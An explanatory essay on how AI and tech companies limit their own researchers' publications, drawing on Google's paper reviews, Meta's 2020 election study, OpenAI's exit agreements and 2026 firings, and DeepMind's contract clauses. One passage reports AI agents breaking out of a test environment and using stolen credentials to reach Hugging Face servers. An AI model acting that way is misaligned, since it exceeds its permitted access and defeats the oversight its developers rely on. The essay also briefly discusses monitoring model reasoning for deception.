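# Company Promises or Legal Mandates: How to Protect the Independence of Researchers at AI Companies

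## What is in dispute

Research independence is the freedom to choose questions, reach conclusions and make them known without an employer or sponsor altering or blocking them. AI companies employ many people who study how AI systems affect users and society, and those companies decide what their staff may publish. The dispute is about what should protect the researchers. Some people would rely on voluntary safeguards, which a company adopts by choice. Others want mandates or outside review. Mandates are legal duties enforced by a regulator or court. In outside review, people the company does not employ examine its systems, evidence or claims.

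Outsiders cannot simply do the work instead, because they get access to the systems later. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) point out that researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use models months before the public can. An employee can already test whether a model due next spring will mislead people, while a professor has to wait for its release.

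### Why companies study their own harms

Some companies fund a large amount of research that can reveal problems with their own products. In 2020 Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, counted more than 200 papers on responsible AI among the thousand or so projects of the previous year. Companies do this work partly because they have to know how a product fails before they can fix it. OpenAI's economists give a more public-spirited reason in *The “How” and “Why”*. They write that the company's data record the economic effects of AI in real time, and that their job is to turn those data into something policymakers and other researchers can use.

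Companies also bring in outside researchers to gain credibility. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who spent three years observing a research partnership between Meta and outside academics, told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Meta's own researchers knew scholars and politicians would take their work seriously only if it looked credible. He thought this was the main reason Meta brought outsiders in. According to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a company that hires professors gets new talent who keep some of an outside expert's authority.

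This motive gives the company a reason to leave researchers alone, because the authority is worth paying for only while readers believe that the company would release a damaging result. It also gives the company a reason to keep up the appearance of independence while quietly managing the few results that would seriously hurt it. According to the same article, employees of Facebook and YouTube have alleged, or leaked evidence, that their employers kept findings of harm to users private.

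### How a paper gets out of the building

Google's procedure is unusually well documented because Reuters obtained internal pages and correspondence about it in 2020. Google researchers submit papers they want to publish to an internal system called PubApprove. Judging by an email from Dean quoted on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the rule covers every outside paper with a Google employee as an author, and a team drawn from several departments reads each one. Dean said that authors must allow two weeks, according to Vice's *Google’s firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. The standard check is for problems such as trade secrets, which are information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

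*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters report carried in Insurance Journal, describes another layer of review that Google added in 2020. Under the new rule, researchers should consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on any of dozens of subjects, including face analysis, China, the oil industry, self-driving cars and bias in Google's own services. Managers could still step in at the end, and one paper took more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers.

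Few people object to a check for trade secrets. But the reviewers who make it can also judge a paper's tone, and an author may not be able to tell which they are doing. Google conceded part of this complaint. Dean told staff in early 2021 that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing", according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*, and the company promised a questionnaire that would exempt most papers from the extra vetting.

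### Where a finding can stop

Company pressure can affect research as early as the choice of question. A researcher who foresees months of meetings with lawyers may pick another subject, which leaves no blocked paper to point to. Pressure can next come through access to data. OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange*, a programme for outside economists, offers the use of company tools and datasets, but each project runs under agreed milestones, data rules and review. OpenAI also selects the researchers, so it can turn down an economist before there is any finding to suppress.

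Wording is also in dispute, and it is where the record on Google is most specific. Nicholas Carlini, co-author of a paper showing that language models can leak the text they learned from, told colleagues that company lawyers had required him to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". According to Silicon UK's summary of his account, the lawyers also made him and his co-authors delete references to Google technology and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted content. In another case, a senior manager asked that a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks what YouTube shows next, "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft had warned that such systems can promote disinformation, but the published version said they can promote accurate information, Insurance Journal reported. The manager had added that the request did not mean hiding from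 real challenges, but a reader would have trouble finding the original warning in the published version.

A company can also refuse to release research, or delay it. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) describes an employees' letter saying that Google managers told researchers to retract a 2020 paper on the risks of large language models or take their names off it. Dean said the reason was that the paper ignored relevant research. Commercial rivalry has since become an open motive. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers there often have to persuade several colleagues that publication is worthwhile. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring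 more AI research to light* (2025) noted that the drop in publishing extends beyond one firm. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is delaying a paper for competitive reasons or to avoid embarrassment. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces both what four people told Wired, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and OpenAI's reply that it had only widened the team's scope.

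Last, the company can fire the author. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now a firing offence, everyone left at the company has to guess what is allowed. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to their speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whichever account is right, a dismissal also affects what colleagues decide to write next.

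### Four forms of protection

An internal policy, a public pledge, a contract or a statute can protect researchers' independence. To see how these differ, suppose that Mara, a psychologist at an AI company, finds that its chatbot becomes too agreeable in long conversations. When users say they want to stop taking a prescribed medicine, it encourages them 2% of the time early in a conversation and 11% of the time after a hundred messages. Her paper draws on conversation logs and includes some information about how the company trained the model. A new version of the chatbot goes on sale in five weeks.

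**Internal policy.** The staff handbook allows researchers to publish safety work after review. Mara's research director can block the paper, and so can the lawyers or the public relations team if the review includes them. Management can also rewrite the handbook. Mara can appeal, but everyone who might hear the appeal reports to the same chief executive. If she resigns in protest, her confidentiality agreement probably still covers the logs.

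**Public pledge.** The company has publicly said that it never suppresses safety findings. Facebook made a similar promise in 2020, when it said it would not restrict the questions or conclusions of the academics studying that year's US election (Facebook, 2020). In Mara's company, the same people as before can still stop the paper, but they will avoid the word "block". They will call the work unfinished and ask for one more study, due after the launch. Mara can remind them of the pledge and, if she is prepared to risk her job, take the matter to a journalist. A breach would embarrass the company, but further consequences are doubtful, since a court would want to know how definite the promise was and whether anyone had relied on it to their loss. People may also disagree about whether the company broke its pledge. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner describes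 a dispute over Google's military work and accuses powerful institutions of abandoning their AI ethics promises, but he also reports that the laboratory's chief insisted its principles had not changed.

Mara's contract includes a publication right, which lets her publish findings without a company veto. The company has thirty days to read the paper and may ask only for the redaction of trade secrets or personal data. The director can no longer refuse the paper because its findings are gloomy. But the two sides can still disagree about what counts as a trade secret, and if the contract lets the company decide, it could remove the passage on training that explains the whole result. Mara can sue or go to arbitration at her own expense, but she will very likely get a decision only after the launch. The company cannot cancel the right while the contract runs, but it does not have to offer the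 same right to the next researcher. A contract can also restrict the researcher, for example through a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company.

How well a statute protects Mara depends on its terms. One kind of law bars the company from punishing her for taking her finding to a regulator. If the company does punish her, she can complain to an agency or a court and perhaps win back her job or her lost pay. But this law doesn't give her a right to publish, so the director can still keep the paper out of the journals while the regulator reads it and possibly does nothing. Another kind of law requires the company to disclose certain risks whether or not Mara speaks up. If it covers only catastrophes, such as help with building a biological weapon, it doesn't cover bad medical advice, and Mara must again rely on the company's handbook.

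### The revocability argument

The case for mandates rests largely on one line of reasoning:

1. Research on a company is independent only if the company cannot stop or alter it when the results are unwelcome.
2. A company can withdraw, narrow or reinterpret a protection that it granted by its own choice.
3. It has the strongest reason to do so when a finding is damaging, which is when the researcher needs the protection.
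4. Therefore voluntary safeguards do not secure independence in the cases that matter most.
5. Only a law, or a reviewer whom the company does not control, can put the protection beyond the company's reach.
6. Therefore research independence needs mandates or outside review.

The claim about withdrawal is too strong for contracts, which bind a company for as long as they run. The claim about motive is partly an empirical question, and a company's interest in its credibility counts against it. A company that has spent years and a lot of money earning a reputation for candour may decide that one bad headline would do it less harm than losing that reputation. But this interest restrains a company only when outsiders can see the breach, as they can when it sacks a researcher but not when a question is never asked.

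The deepest disagreement is over the opening premise, because it makes independence depend on what a company could do rather than what it does. Wagner judged the Meta research trustworthy but still described it as "independence by permission". Someone who only wants to know whether those findings are sound can accept that arrangement. A regulator who has to decide today how far to rely on next year's findings has much less reason to accept it, since the company has not yet given permission for next year's research.

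Laws can also be revoked. Legislatures repeal them, agencies leave them unenforced, and in the United States a federal statute can override state laws. Many Republicans in Congress, and one or two influential Democrats, want to override state AI laws this way, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. But a mandate changes who can revoke a protection and how hard it is to do so. A company can change its handbook with a memo, while repealing a law takes a public vote by legislators, whom the company can only lobby. An agency that quietly stops enforcing a rule is closer to a company changing its handbook than to a legislature repealing a law.

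Opponents argue that mandates also have drawbacks. Disclosure duties could reveal trade secrets to competitors, and a precise account of how a model fails can help people attack or misuse it. Companies bound by such rules might fall behind rivals that are not. A company that cannot withhold bad findings may also stop paying people to look for them. Wagner's remarks to Hendrix lend this worry some support. He said that companies would resist stronger protection for their researchers because it exposes the companies to bad news.

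How much these points matter depends on the particular protection. Protections differ in who can withdraw them (a manager, a board, a contracting partner or a legislature), who decides what is withheld, and what remedy exists when someone breaks them. A publication right gives little protection if the company alone defines a trade secret. For Mara, the date of the remedy matters almost as much as its size, because a ruling in her favour next year won't help the people who start using the new version in five weeks.

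## Meta's 2020 election study and the phrase "independence by permission"

In August 2020, Facebook (now Meta) announced a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. It let outside academics, including some long-standing critics, study its products, and invited an observer to follow the project and publish what he saw. His account shows in detail what happens when research on a company depends on its consent.

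### The terms

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its other 15 members. None of the 17 took money from Facebook. Under Facebook's published terms, the academics and the company's researchers had to write down their hypotheses and planned analyses before the studies began. They would release these plans with the results so that readers could notice if any results had been left out. The company could read each paper before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject a paper. These rules supported its promise not to restrict the academics' questions or conclusions.

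Only Meta's employees could work with the raw data on individual users, and they ran analyses while the academics checked the code and watched the results on a shared screen. The academics could have gotten the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, as scholars in such collaborations often do. They refused because they wanted to remain wholly independent, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023).

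The observer was Michael Wagner, the journalism professor who coined the phrase "independence by permission". He attended about 350 online meetings, read emails, drafts and journal reviews, and drew on 41 interviews. Hendrix put the time spent in meetings alone at more than 500 hours. The academics had contracts with the company and might have sued if it breached them, but the more likely penalty was a damning report from Wagner in a leading journal.

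### What the access made possible

Outside researchers cannot change how Facebook ranks posts, so Meta did it for the academics in one experiment. From late September to late December 2020, it gave a randomly chosen group of users a feed with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their survey answers showed no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge.

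Meta's help also let academics run a larger version of an experiment they had already run without it, in which they pay people to leave Facebook for a while. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), Meta placed invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users. The final Facebook sample of 19,857 people was more than ten times as large as any the researchers knew of in earlier experiments of this type. They offered 27% of these people $150 to stay off Facebook for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Leaving Facebook made people less politically active, mainly online, but had almost no effect on polarisation or turnout.

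### Wagner's verdict

Wagner's article appeared in Science in July 2023 alongside the first papers. He judged the work rigorous, transparent and ethical, and said readers could trust it. He also found that Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to a press report excerpted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*. But he argued that nobody should treat the project as a model.

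He reached this view by listing what research on a platform needs to be truly independent, a list he discussed with Hendrix. One requirement is that the research not rely wholly on the company for funding. This study did, because Meta covered the cost, although the academics took no pay. Refusing pay also limited who could take part. The academics had money from their own institutions for research assistants and a public relations firm, money that scholars in many other places could not have found.

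Researchers should have the raw data, but the academics in this study did not. Researchers should also be able to learn from insiders how the platform works. According to Wagner, the academics learned a great deal about what data Meta stores and how it organises it, but he did not think they had learned everything. Researchers should also be able to decide which work comes first. The academics agreed to the order of the papers, but Meta guided the choice.

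Meta could also refuse a proposal on privacy or legal grounds, although the academics controlled the research design, the interpretation and the writing. Some of the academics had wanted to design changes to Facebook and test whether these made polarisation better or worse. Meta only let them remove or reorder what was already there, so they could test whether an existing feature did harm but not whether a new one would help.

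Wagner concluded that "independence by permission is not independent at all", a line that Times Higher Education quotes. He also wrote in the same article that the collaboration "resulted in independent research". The two statements are compatible only if the first is about the arrangement with Meta and the second is about the papers. The academics were free to reach their own conclusions, but only within a study whose limits Meta had set.

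### How the host shaped the agenda

Much of Meta's influence came from its staff knowing things the outside researchers didn't. "Researchers don't know what they don't know," Wagner wrote in a passage quoted in CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were very unlikely to volunteer information.

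One episode fits that description. The academics leading one of the papers wanted data on who follows whom, but Meta would not provide it for individual users. After Science had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have network data. A Meta researcher replied that this would have been possible. When the academic pointed out that Meta had refused, the researcher explained that the company had other kinds of network data, which another group in the project was using. The paper was published without the data, and Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

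This weakens one of the academics' main safeguards. Princeton SPIA reports that Meta could reject a study design only if it was infeasible or raised legal or privacy problems. An outside lawyer can assess a legal objection, and an outside expert can probably assess a privacy objection. But when Meta's staff say that something is infeasible, an outsider who has never seen the company's databases has to take their word for it.

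The order of publication also favoured Meta. Its researchers expected the experiments to show small effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. When the first four papers came out, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for the state of American politics. In *Does social media polarize voters?*, a press excerpt from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Wagner says that one could read this order as a way of showing that Meta's platforms did not need new regulation. But he also offered Hendrix an innocent explanation. The experiments were the quickest to analyse, and leading journals like studies that establish cause and effect. The academics therefore had their own good reasons to agree, and Meta did not have to overrule anyone. The academics could instead have begun with a paper broadly describing what circulates on Facebook. That paper was a much bigger job,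 and its lead author needed it for a tenure case.

Meta also had a say in what counted as confidential. In a third experiment, which removed political advertisements from people's feeds, the academics had planned to report how many minutes a day participants spent on each platform. Meta regarded those figures as sensitive business information, so the academics could report usage only relative to the sample average. The omission is minor. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* mainly found that removing the advertisements had no detectable effect, and that finding does not depend on the missing figures. But readers cannot check whether the figures were too sensitive to publish.

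### The case for the arrangement

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave a more generous account in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. He wrote that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that the company had no authority to restrict their findings. His claim about the findings matches what the academics say, but his unqualified claim of operational independence is hard to reconcile with the refusals over new features and network data.

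Several of the academics defend the project too. Andrew Guess, who led the paper on chronological feeds, called the project "a successful model for collaboration" that produced credible evidence while protecting users' privacy. Allcott and colleagues stress that the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan and the text. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject a charge that Meta controlled the coding of variables, the step that turns raw records into measurements. They also agree that corporations have too much power over access to data, so they can defend how the team worked without disputing Wagner's complaint about who gave it access.

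Some results that did not flatter Meta were also published. People who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election reported being slightly happier and less depressed or anxious, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, than those who left for only one week, according to the *US 2020 Election Study* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A paper published in 2026 found that networks of deceptive accounts had reached at least 37 million US Facebook users during the election. The publication of these findings is evidence that Meta kept its promise, but weaker evidence of what it would have done with a result that threatened its business, because the effect on mood was small and outsiders had set up the deceptive accounts.

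The best practical argument for taking part is that the academics had no better option. No US law entitled them to Meta's data, and the European Union's right of access to platform data came later. Wagner accepts that they probably could not have done the work any other way. Even a right to data would not have been enough for the feed experiment, because someone inside Meta still had to change what thousands of people saw. This justifies the academics' decision in 2020, but Wagner's objection was to using the same arrangement again.

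### What critics found later

Meta's promises did not limit how it could describe the results. Clegg wrote that the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious scholar had blamed social media alone, and that parts of Clegg's statement went beyond what the papers showed. He also said that an election campaign is about the least likely time to find a fall in polarisation. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected.

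In 2024 critics pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm while the feed experiment was running. These "break-glass" measures were meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group was supposed to show what Facebook's normal algorithm does, but for part of the study it was using an emergency version. Guess and his co-authors had not reported the changes.

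The original paper reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a different set of Meta's data and estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the gap between the two feeds. If so, readers of the original paper could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation.

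Science printed the criticism as a letter and added an editorial. Its editors wanted to attach the caveat to the paper more prominently than a letter would, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by Slashdot. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimate is weakened because the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently and the dates do not match exactly. Guess and his co-authors had also warned that their results might have differed under another ranking system. The letter addresses what people saw more directly than whether it changed their opinions.

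Meta could do all this without breaking a promise, because the academics had to register their plans in advance but the company did not have to register changes to its product. Bagchi and colleagues do not say that Meta made the changes to influence the study, but they point out that a platform that knows researchers are watching could adjust its algorithm to look better. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or exactly what they did.

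Kevin Munger, a political scientist, thinks the experiments are beautiful but doubts how much anyone can learn from them. He argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that platforms change so fast that findings about them soon go out of date. Instagram moved to a far more algorithmic feed after the study, so the results for its 2020 feed were already outdated when they were published in 2023. Scientists normally deal with this kind of doubt by repeating an experiment, but here they would need Meta's permission, and the Facebook of 2020 no longer exists. Meta planned to give other researchers de-identified data, which would let them check the calculations but not rerun the experiments. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that early scholars in the field feared such a future, in which a privileged few would use private data to write papers that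 nobody else could replicate.

Munger also thinks the project's statistical caution benefited Meta. In the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, leaving appeared to reduce support for Donald Trump by the equivalent of about 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. A study that tests many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance, so the academics had committed to a stricter threshold, which this result narrowly missed. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the lead researchers, told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the effect, if real, could change the outcome of a close election. The academics chose the threshold themselves and for sound reasons, so this was not interference, but a strict threshold can lead to an uncertain harm being reported as "no significant effect", which benefits Meta.

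According to Giglietto's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger proposes that the law require platforms to determine and disclose their own effects. Giglietto's summary also gives the reported cost of the 2020 project as $20–25 million, or about 0.019% of Meta's 2023 revenue, so cost is unlikely to prevent another study.

### No second study

Meta did not repeat the arrangement for the 2024 presidential election. A week before the vote, US Senator Markey (2024) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that he had learned Meta was running no similar project, and that the company had also ended access to a key research tool. Tech Policy Press reported that Meta did agree to share data on social media and well-being with a select group of academics through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, but this is much less than letting academics rearrange a live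 feed during an election. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics says in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary on an article co-written by Tucker, that real-world experiments on platform features generally need the platform's cooperation, "which rarely happens". No comparable partnership has come to light since.

Meta promised the academics freedom within one study and never promised a second. It could end the arrangement by not offering it again, and the academics had no grounds for complaint. This supports Wagner's argument better than anything that went wrong inside the project.

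### From visiting academics to employees

Wagner was writing about outside academics, who keep their university posts and salaries if they fall out with Meta. The 17 could have quit the project together and told the press why, and Meta would have lost the credibility it had invited them to provide. Wagner's worry about permission applies with more force to employees, who lose their income as well as their access if they quit, and whose projects the company can usually give to someone else. Meta's own researchers in the project were co-authors of the papers, but the outside academics had the final say over the text.

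Wagner's observation about knowledge applies less easily to employees. Mara, the psychologist in the earlier example, knows which conversation logs her company keeps because she works with them. She would not have spent months unaware that a colleague had usable network data, or at least she could have looked for herself. Employees often know what to ask for, which the visiting academics did not always know, but unlike the academics, they need the company's agreement to publish what they find. The academics faced this tradeoff when they turned down temporary jobs at Meta that would have given them the raw data but made Meta their employer.

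Wagner thought that the freedom of outsiders depends partly on the freedom of insiders. He told Hendrix that new regulations should protect researchers at social media companies so that they can share more data and speak more openly about how their companies work. With that protection, a Meta researcher who knew about the network data might have mentioned them while the academics could still use them. Wagner could not rule out that the problem was a simple misunderstanding, which no regulation would have prevented. But Facebook made its 2020 promises to the 17 outsiders, and it made no matching promise that its own researchers could publish whatever they found.

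## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind let their own researchers say

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both review their researchers' papers before release, and their staff sign confidentiality agreements covering what they learn at work. Some have also signed non-disparagement clauses, which restrict criticism of the company even when it reveals nothing confidential. A confidentiality agreement would stop Mara from describing her chatbot logs, even neutrally. If she had signed a non-disparagement clause, she couldn't call her employer reckless even if she relied only on newspaper reports.

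### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed.

A company normally has to sue to enforce a non-disparagement clause, and the lawsuit draws attention to the criticism. OpenAI could put pressure on former employees without suing because it controlled their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit that April after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Most people would probably have signed, and outsiders could not have known whether a former employee was silent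 because they had no complaints or because they were afraid of losing their equity.

OpenAI retreated within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. By the end of the month, the company had promised not to cancel vested equity and had released former employees from the clause, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. No court or regulator had ordered these changes, and no legislature could have acted that fast. But the pressure began only after people had talked about terms the company wanted kept secret.

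The confidentiality agreements stayed in force. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that such agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories offered few details. The agreements would explain the lack of detail, but it's also possible that the signatories had little to reveal. Only someone authorized to see the confidential material could determine which explanation is correct.

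### Findings that stayed inside OpenAI

Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who left that October, made a milder complaint. He wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, in a post that Fortune (2024) covered in a later article.

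Brundage's account deserves some weight because he showed little sign of a grudge. Altman and others commented on a draft of his post. Brundage accepted that a company may reasonably limit what its staff publish, and said he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also noted that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from industry. If so, OpenAI's restrictions hurt OpenAI itself, because readers who assume that its researchers write what suits the company will discount their honest warnings too.

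The most specific allegation about withheld findings is in Wired's December 2025 report on OpenAI's economic research. Wired reported that at least two researchers, including the economist Tom Cunningham, had left over the company's reluctance to publish bad news. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described the economic research team as "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI", according to Windows Central. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, rejected the complaint in an internal memo, arguing that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it has to act on the problems AI causes as well as study them.

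Neither Kwon's argument nor the company's public reply that it had only widened the team's scope fully answers the allegation, because a team can take on more subjects, and even work on remedies, while its managers shelve a paper on job losses. But the evidence against OpenAI is thinner than the evidence against Google in the earlier cases, where leaked emails let readers compare drafts with the published versions. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison for the economists' drafts, so it is unclear whether the company buried sound results or rejected weak ones and left the researchers resentful. A labour ministry deciding how much to spend on retraining call-centre workers would want to know which, but it probably doesn't know the drafts exist.

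### Three dismissals and two accounts

The dismissals of October 2026 followed a security breach. In July OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. According to ABC News, the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems by agreement with their developers, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

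About a month later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing material with an outside AI safety organisation. The three give different accounts of what they did.

Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak does not deny the conversations, and says that talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, Korbak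 and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation. They say that Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time, and that METR would not have trusted OpenAI without close contact.

Balesni, who was working on a different issue, wanted AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models open to monitoring. Many AI models work through a problem in written steps, which people or other software can check for signs of deception, but some newer designs may leave less to read. A joint commitment would have been hard to negotiate without talking to people outside OpenAI. By the researchers' account, Balesni coordinated with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

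In Wang's account, which involves no outsider, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident because her inbox did not show which account a message was meant for, and she says she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source for an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo. They write that OpenAI never raised the rumour with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

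An OpenAI spokesperson accused the three fired researchers of a "pattern of misconduct" that broke the company's rules on research information and went beyond sharing with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a blog post relaying reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three for their contributions to AI safety and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken and how it protects employees who raise concerns.

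The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The researchers say Korbak talked to METR, Balesni gave material to people outside the company and Wang opened an email she should not have seen, but they deny acting without authority. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say they followed the norms of the time. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information while its managers, in an emergency, encourage staff to give investigators what they need. Whether Korbak broke the rule would then depend on who had approved which messages, and neither side has published that.

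The motive is also disputed. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, which the company denies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of CNBC's report, all three had posted in September about safety or had urged AI companies to pace their progress. This is weak evidence of retaliation, because 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for such pacing and nobody has reported mass firings among the signatories. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the same two positions on 23 October.

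OpenAI may have innocent reasons for saying so little. Naming the secrets that someone mishandled can expose them again, and employers often avoid discussing former staff for fear of a lawsuit. A company that has just had a serious security failure also needs to be able to dismiss people who are careless with the details of it. But when OpenAI says so little, its remaining researchers have to take its word that the rules have not changed. An arbitrator sworn to secrecy could read the messages and announce only whether the three had permission. There is no public sign that OpenAI has offered this. The researchers addressed their appeal to the company's own safety bodies.

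Companies have given similar reasons for acting against researchers before. In January 2021 Google locked Margaret Mitchell out of its network. Mitchell led research on AI ethics and had publicly criticised the company's treatment of a colleague. Google told Fortune (2021) that its systems had detected an account taking thousands of files and sharing them with external accounts, and it fired Mitchell the next month. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said in a podcast interview that the company had called him a leaker for sending a planning document on safety to three outside researchers. He had sent it for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive, and he too said this was normal at the time. OpenAI said the security concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

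Each company may have had good reasons. But a colleague deciding whether to show a draft to an outside expert cannot check those reasons, and it is easier for her not to share it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the company's memo agreed with their recommendations. If the rules said which manager could approve an exchange, and that manager kept a record, a case like Korbak's would be decided by checking a document rather than by comparing two recollections of what was normal in August.

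### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power more efficiently through the electrical grid. She resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). Her contract forbade her to criticise the company publicly, but she gave interviews anyway and encouraged others to do the same. Colleagues then reportedly checked their own contracts and found similar clauses that lasted for life (Ette Media, *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'*, 2026).

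Much of what Liguori objected to was already public, and her work on the grid had little to do with military AI. The non-disparagement clause covered nearly all of her criticism, most of which a confidentiality agreement would not have covered. A lifetime clause also applies long after the job ends, so an engineer who left in 2026 could not criticise a product that Google launches in 2040.

On 3 November the Washington Post reported that staff in London were pressing Google to delete the clause. Dozens had joined an internal discussion about it, and some brought up George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reported Google's reply that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has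 changed its terms for new hires. Google also said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. But The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* noted that it had not rewritten the old contracts.

This leaves out the people who probably know most about DeepMind's current systems. The new terms do not help current employees who signed old contracts, and Google's assurance helps them only if they quit and lose access to the evidence. The assurance is also weaker than a change to the contract. Later management could decide to enforce the clause, and a former employee who had relied on the assurance might have to argue the point in court. If Google deleted the clause, it could not restore it without the employee's agreement.

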